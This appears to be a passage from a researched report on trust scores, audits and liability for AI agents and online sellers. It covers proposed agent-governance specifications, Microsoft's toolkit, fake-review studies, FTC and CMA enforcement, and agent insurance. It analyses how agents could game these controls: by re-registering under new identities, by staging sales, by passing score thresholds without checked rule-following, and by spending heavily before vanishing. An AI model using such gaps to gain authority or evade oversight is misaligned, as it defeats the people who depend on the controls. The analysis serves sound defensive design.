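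*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) models agent scoring on credit bureaus and invites companies such as Experian to issue the scores. Scores run from 0 to 1, and new agents start between 0.40 and 0.60. Whoever uses a score decides what it permits, but each issuer chooses its own formula, so a threshold of 0.7 can mean different things for different issuers. As with the beta score, an agent whose score has fallen below the starting range can gain by returning under a new identity, unless the issuer can tell that the new agent has the same owner.

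Hood recommends that a score used to approve a purchase be no more than 30 seconds old, but allows issuers to go five minutes between updates. If an issuer updated every five minutes, the score would be recent enough only a tenth of the time. Even a recently calculated score can be based on old evidence.

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) relies more on human approval. The system measures, for example, how often an agent reaches its goals and whether it asks for help at the right moments. It can recommend more authority after 20 sessions, but a person has to approve every increase. Within the authority already granted, however, access rules can use the scores directly. In one example, an agent may read health records without further approval once its scores for judgment and self-assessment are high enough.

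The rules for reducing authority seem backwards. The system may reduce an agent's authority automatically only when the warning is mild. In serious cases a person has to approve the cut, so the agent keeps its authority until someone responds. Sato's rules for inactive agents also conflict. One forbids a score to rise without new evidence, while another lets a poor score drift back up to the starting level.

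Developers can already install Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which works similarly. In the toolkit's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, agents start at 500 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The software revokes an agent whose score falls below 300, and an example rule stops agents from writing data if they score below 700.

The toolkit counts a completed task as evidence of both good work and obedience to the rules, and gives the agent a mark for each. The two marks make up 45% of the score, and each new result moves a mark a tenth of the way towards that result. If every mark starts in the middle, an agent can reach 700 after 21 successful tasks, even if nobody has checked whether it followed the rules. If an agent completes 50 tasks and then breaks a rule, it gets a zero for obedience and its score drops from 724 to 699, just below the 700 needed to write data. Its next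 successful task takes it back above 700.

An agent can also be penalized for a failure it didn't cause. The toolkit suspends an agent for 15 minutes after 20 failed calls in a row. In Microsoft's example, the calls fail because an outside service is unreliable, but other sample code in the tutorial would record the suspension as a rule violation by the agent.

*AgentCity*, a 2026 proposal for governing economies of AI agents, argues that economic success should never raise an agent's governance score. High earnings show that customers will pay for an agent's work, not that it respects limits. If income brought authority, an agent could use that authority to earn more, and anyone with enough money could buy authority through staged sales. The argument is strongest for powers over other agents or over the rules. For a spending limit, a long record of trouble-free payments is relevant evidence,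 provided the payments were real.

None of these proposals includes data showing that agents with higher scores behave better. Their limits, weights and waiting times are based on judgment.

### Cut-offs, graded limits and inspections

A cut-off is easy to understand and check, but it turns small differences into large ones. Suppose an eBay seller with 400 orders has a 4.5% chance of being late with each one, below the 5% limit. Bad luck will still put the seller over the limit in about a quarter of evaluations. A seller with a 5.5% chance will pass more than a third of the time. Other people may also change their behavior at the cut-off, as mortgage lenders did at a credit score of 620.

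Under a graded rule, such as a fee that rises slightly with each late parcel, bad luck hurts a seller much less than it would under a cutoff. Sellers who would be far from a cutoff also have a reason to improve. eBay's search experiment worked this way, since it only moved sellers up or down the results. But every extra point is worth something to every seller, so more of them have a reason to game the score, and they are harder to spot because they don't cluster just above a cutoff.

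A rule with several levels can still change privileges abruptly. In Sharif's scheme, going from 79 to 80 multiplies the limit per payment by 50, so the last point is worth far more than the ones before it. Extra levels can still help newcomers. Hui, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, studied a field experiment in which a large marketplace added a badge that was easier to get and depended less on a long history. According to Hui, Jin and Liu, an earlier version of that study found that the extra badge helped good new sellers get started.

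An authority can also use the score only to decide whom to inspect. An honest person with a low score is then inspected but keeps their income, and the authority gets new evidence. Cut-offs can block new evidence, as in the Cairn simulations, where agents stopped dealing with low scorers and so learned nothing more about them.

People still have a reason to inflate their scores if a high one keeps inspectors away. Suppose an inspector checks 2% of high scorers' transactions, and someone could gain £1,000 by cheating on one of them. The penalty has to exceed £50,000 to deter them. If the inspector checks 20%, a penalty of just over £5,000 is enough. Inspectors therefore have to check some high scorers at random. Inspection also takes time. The Silk Road seller EnterTheMatrix took a day's orders and disappeared, and an agent that can spend $200,000 in a day could do the same before anyone looked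 at its account. Where losses can mount that quickly, an authority also needs to limit spending, and a high score alone is a poor reason to lift the limit.

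## What can auditing and redesign repair?

Auditors can find made-up entries more easily than staged sales, and checking old entries cannot show that a seller has since become careless. The table compares three checks: matching entries against payments, inspecting the goods or service, and buying something without telling the seller that it is a test.

| Defect | Check of the ledger | Inspection of the goods or service | Test purchase |
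|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated record | Finds it if no payment matches the entry | Finds it if the seller delivered nothing | Doesn't find it |
| Staged transaction | Finds it only if the auditor can trace the money back to the seller | Finds an empty parcel, but not a refunded purchase of real goods | Finds it if the auditor poses as a hired buyer |
| Missing bad outcomes | Finds refunds and unrated sales, but not why buyers stayed silent | Finds faults in the orders inspected | Gives a sample that doesn't depend on who bothers to rate |
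| True entries that no longer predict conduct | Doesn't find it | Finds a drop in current quality | Finds it if the test resembles the sales that matter |

Test purchases are the broadest kind of audit, but an auditor needs a lot of them. If a seller mishandles 5% of orders, 20 test purchases will all go well 36% of the time, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Making 59 purchases costs 59 cents if an AI agent sells translations at one cent each, but ties up £53,100 if a seller offers £900 lenses. Testing the same seller's lens caps instead would reveal little about how it handles lens orders. A seller who plans to vanish could also pass every test until the last day.

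### Requiring a purchase

A marketplace can also make false entries more expensive to post. In 2011, the travel site Expedia accepted a hotel review only from someone who had booked a night at that hotel through the site in the previous six months, while TripAdvisor let anyone post. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared the two sites' reviews of 2,931 hotels in about 49 American cities that were large but not among the very largest.

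The average hotel got one or two stars in 25% of its TripAdvisor reviews and 15% of its Expedia reviews. TripAdvisor's users may simply be harder to please, so the researchers checked whether the gap was wider where somebody had a stronger motive to cheat. A hotel can gain from bad reviews of the hotel next door. A company that owns many hotels has less reason to fake reviews, because getting caught hurts all of its hotels when only one stood to gain. When TripAdvisor caught an executive at an Irish hotel soliciting positive reviews, for example, it put a warning on that hotel's page and also removed reviews from other hotels in the group.

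Both patterns appeared. The gap in bad reviews was 4.7 percentage points wider for hotels within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner than for isolated hotels, or about six extra bad reviews out of 120. Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more five-star reviews out of 120 than chain hotels with large owners.

TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more, which would explain the extra praise. The extra complaints are better evidence of faking, because if they were genuine, guests on only one of the sites would have to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. The study can't be used to estimate the total number of fake reviews, because it detects only differences between kinds of hotel.

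Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night through the site. This made fake reviews more expensive and riskier to post, because the faker had to pay for a night and use a credit card that identified them to Expedia. But such a rule also excludes genuine guests who booked elsewhere. The average hotel had 42 reviews on Expedia and 120 on TripAdvisor, though the sites' popularity may explain part of that difference.

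The protection from requiring proof of payment depends on how much of the purchase price the faker loses. Sellers on Amazon got around a similar check by refunding their reviewers. In the registries for AI agents, where a typical purchase costs one cent, the requirement would raise the cost of a fake rating from a fraction of a cent to little more than a cent. If the seller and the reviewer are the same person, that person gets most of the cent back.

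### How many audits are enough?

Random audits can deter cheating without catching every cheat, as long as the probability of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain.

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 sellers, each of whom could make £300 by staging sales. An audit costs £40 and always uncovers staged sales, and a seller who is caught loses £2,000 in future earnings. To remove the expected gain from staging sales, the marketplace has to audit 15% of sellers, because 0.15 × £2,000 = £300. Those 1,500 audits cost £60,000. If sellers who are caught also forfeit a £4,000 stake, auditing 5% is enough and costs only £20,000. If an audit uncovers staged sales only half the time, the marketplace needs twice as many audits, at twice the cost, with or without the stake.

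The apparent savings from heavy penalties leave out the harm to honest sellers who are wrongly convicted. If 1% of audits wrongly convict an honest seller, the first policy takes £2,000 from each of 15 honest sellers, and the second takes £6,000 from each of five. Both take £30,000 in total, but losing £6,000 may close a small shop that could have survived losing £2,000.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a public planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. Because false accusations do harm, auditing more than is needed to deter cheating makes things worse.

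Their main example is an applicant who needs one more point to get a loan. The loan is worth 1 to the applicant, and getting caught in a lie costs 2, counting the lost loan. The applicant can get the point honestly by earning a credential, which costs 0.6. Faking income costs 0.3 and faking assets costs 0.2. If the lender checks 5% of claims, the risk adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to the cost of each lie, so faking assets costs 0.3 and is still the cheapest choice. If it checks 40%, the risk adds 0.8, and the applicant earns the credential instead. Checking 20% of asset claims and 15% of income claims is enough, because it raises the cost of either lie to 0.6, the same as the credential.

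In the models behind Goodhart's law, a lender could respond to an easily faked fact only by giving it less weight. With audits, the lender can keep using a fact that predicts repayment well and make lying about it unprofitable. But if actually improving costs applicants more than the loan is worth, audits will make them give up.

### Where audits fail

An audit rate that deters most sellers does little to deter those with little to lose. In the marketplace example, a seller who plans to close next month might forfeit only £200 of future earnings if caught, so cheating for a gain of £300 would pay even if an audit were certain. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that if an authority has to audit everyone at the same rate, the best rate usually leaves some people cheating, because deterring the last few would cost more than it saves. Some fraud can therefore remain even when audits are well designed.

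Cheats can also switch methods. Suppose there are four ways to cheat, each seller knows two of them, and an audit rate of 50% makes any one of them unprofitable. If the authority's budget allows audit rates that add up to 100%, auditing all four methods at 25% deters nobody, while auditing two at 50% deters only the sellers who know just those two. With many methods and a fixed budget, finding the best combination of audit rates is computationally intractable in general, but it becomes manageable if the authority can buy as many audits as are worth their price.

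*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) shows whom to audit when people report facts about themselves and everyone above a cut-off gets a benefit. The best policy is to choose at random, with equal probability, among everyone who could have gained by lying. An agency shouldn't waste audits on people who already qualify on its own records. If it checked some plausible lies less often than others, people would switch to the lies it checked less.

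With 50 audits for 200 such applicants, each has a 25% chance of being audited. A liar who is caught loses the benefit and pays a fine, so the fine has to be at least three times the value of the benefit to deter lying. With 20 audits, it has to be at least nine times the value.

Auditing is harder when only a fixed number of top scorers can win. A bigger exaggeration then improves an applicant's chances, and auditing the winners at random is only approximately the best policy. This is a reason to use cut-offs instead, despite the distortions they cause. But even with a cut-off, it can be intractable to work out whether any audit policy would make everyone tell the truth.

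All these results depend on the assumption that an audit reveals the truth. That is reasonable for a claim about income, which a lender can check with an employer, but doubtful for a staged sale, where the auditor may have no way to see the refund.

### What the law adds

A marketplace earns commission on staged sales as well as real ones, so it may not look very hard for the staged ones. Governments have started to impose their own penalties.

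A US Federal Trade Commission rule on consumer reviews took effect on 21 October 2024 (KJK, *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement*, 2026). It bans fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience, and reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection (Inside Privacy, *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*). It also bans payment that depends on whether the review is positive or negative (Mondaq, *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule*). The payment ban covers Amazon's refunded five-star reviews, but not rebates like Taobao's.

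The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If each fake review counts as one violation, a review that earns a seller $50 stops being worthwhile once the chance of paying the full penalty exceeds about 1 in 1,000. The weak point is therefore the probability of punishment. The FTC's first public enforcement action came 14 months after the rule took effect, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) notes that the letters were not formal findings of violations. A large fine also does little to deter a seller the agency can't find.

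Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and undisclosed paid ones since April 2025. It also makes businesses that publish reviews responsible for preventing fakes, which puts the duty on those best placed to check. Cripps' *Fake reviews* (2026) warns that a company can therefore be liable for reviews it didn't know were false. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the act, can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover.

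The CMA began by examining more than 100 review publishers and sending advisory letters to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). This does not show that fake reviews became rarer. TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* reports that the CMA opened its first formal fake-review cases under the act on 27 March 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons names the five companies as Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists.

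The CMA is investigating whether Dignity, which runs crematoria, asked staff to write positive reviews, and whether Pasta Evangelists gave customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews (BCLP's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews*). When it announced the cases, it had not concluded whether any of the five companies involved had broken the law. It is also examining how companies moderate reviews and calculate star ratings, which could reveal missing complaints as well as fake praise. The first fine under the act did not involve reviews. Euro Car Parks was fined £473,000 in February 2026 for failing to answer a request for information (A&L Goodbody's *A new era for consumer protection*).

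Credit files have a different protection, which is that the people in them can dispute errors. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets Americans dispute an entry free of charge. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. The FTC study in which one person in five got an error corrected suggests that this right is valuable. But borrowers dispute only the entries that hurt them, so errors that raise their scores, such as a stranger's well-kept credit card, stay in place. Borrowers also can't use a dispute to challenge the formula that produces the score.

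### Measuring what each trick costs

A scorer could measure how easy each fact is to fake and weight it accordingly. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a test of this idea with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya already used phone records to decide who could borrow, and borrowers had learned to raise their limits by changing their habits. The researchers built an app that recorded how participants used their phones, but not what they said or wrote, and paid them each week.

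In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behavior, which gave the researchers a baseline. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one habit, such as three shillings for each text sent. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while a cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. In general, texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. People also differed in how easily they could game the system, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

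The researchers then compared a standard scoring rule with one that allowed for how hard each behavior is to fake. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned which rule applied and whether the participant could see the formula. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.40 cents per outgoing text, while the adjusted rule deducted 0.11. Both gave similar credit for outgoing calls, which are harder to fake. The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, across rules for income, intelligence-test scores and overall phone activity.

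| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Formula shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Showing people the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23%. When people could see the formula, the adjusted rule's error was 13% smaller than the standard rule's. The researchers estimated that openness increased error by about 8%, comparing the adjusted rule when shown with the standard rule when hidden. This slightly understates the increase, because the adjusted rule also did better than the standard rule when both were hidden. Showing the adjusted rule increased its error by 13% compared with hiding it.

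The experiment is good evidence that measuring the cost of gaming can help, but it doesn't show how much a lender would gain. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they never predicted repayment. Phone habits also predicted some other outcomes very poorly. Three habits explained less than 2% of the variation in income before anyone had a reason to cheat. The comparison in which participants were shown the formula rests on fewer than 500 weekly observations.

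A marketplace could hardly pay its sellers to stage sales just to learn what staging costs, but it could ask people who know the business. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers, local staff and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to rewards. The costs implied by their answers were too low overall but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. That may be enough to decide which facts should get less weight in a score.

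### Does it help to keep the formula secret?

Secrecy slowed gaming in the Kenyan experiment. Participants who were told only to use their phones "like a high-income earner" tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. These changes were too erratic to rule out chance. Participants who saw the formula tended to change their behavior in the direction it rewarded.

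A secret is hard to keep when many people stand to gain or lose money by it, and a scorer that relies on one has to keep refitting the formula as people work it out. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how badly this can go, the standard rule's error rose from 0.27 to almost 4,000 once people responded to it. Refitting on all the data so far cut the error to 8 in two rounds, but took about a thousand rounds to get close to 1.94, which the adjusted rule achieved immediately. When the scorer used only the latest data, the formula swung back and forth without settling.

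Secrecy also harms honest people. They can't check or improve their scores, and if they are accused of staging sales, they can't answer the charge without knowing which sales looked suspicious. European data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that make decisions about them, so an authority there can't rely on complete secrecy.

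Random audits can avoid much of this conflict. In both audit models, the authority announces its policy in advance and still deters cheating, because nobody knows whom it will check. A marketplace could publish its formula, audit rate and penalties, and keep secret only which sellers it will audit next month. If it also wants to hide some of its methods for detecting fraud, it should at least show an accused seller the evidence before imposing a serious penalty, even if this helps a few cheats learn how they were caught.

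### Paying for failures instead of predicting them

A buyer who is sure of compensation has less need to know whether a seller is trustworthy. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard for AI agents, which would guarantee compensation when a job goes wrong. For ordinary work, such as writing a report, the customer's fee would go into escrow, and the agent would receive it only after someone had checked the result.

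Escrow isn't enough when the agent has to handle the customer's money before anyone can check the work, so the standard adds an underwriter, which promises to cover losses in return for a premium. In the paper's example, a customer wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges the customer 20 cents and requires the agent to deposit $1. If the agent fails in a way the agreement covers, it can lose the deposit, and the underwriter reimburses the customer up to an agreed limit. If the agent refuses to pay the deposit, the customer can cancel the job or go ahead without cover.

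To set the premium, the underwriter multiplies the chance of failure by the loss the deposit won't cover, then adds a margin. Suppose a job puts $100 at risk, the agent deposits $40, and the chance of failure is 10%. The fair premium is 0.10 × $60 = $6, or $7.20 with a 20% margin.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew each agent's true risk and charged no margin, customers' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost money. A premium with no margin breaks even on average, so the underwriter's loss was bad luck, and a real underwriter needs a margin and reserves to survive such losses. With a margin of 100%, only 13% of customers bought cover, and customers' losses fell by 24%. Both reductions overstate the benefit to customers because they leave out the premiums.

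The results were much worse when the underwriter misjudged the risk. An underwriter that missed every sign of danger charged so little that 82% of customers bought cover, and its losses were almost 50 times as large. High demand for insurance may therefore just mean that it is underpriced.

Hua and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is estimating risk, not handling payments. An underwriter needs to know how often agents fail at each kind of task, how much each failure costs, how both change under unusual conditions, and how many agents could fail at once. The simulation treats failures as independent, but agents that run on the same AI model may share a fault. The simulation also leaves out false claims and the possibility that an agent becomes less careful once somebody else pays for its mistakes.

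To estimate an agent's risk, an underwriter would probably start with its past transactions, so premiums would again depend on a trust score. If an agent with a 10% failure rate stages enough sales to look like one with 2%, the fair premium in the example drops from $6 to $1.20, and the underwriter loses an average of $4.80 per job. But the underwriter bears that loss itself, so it has a reason to audit the record. Compensation also works only for harm that people can price. It can replace $100 lost in a bad currency trade, but a leaked medical record has no agreed price.
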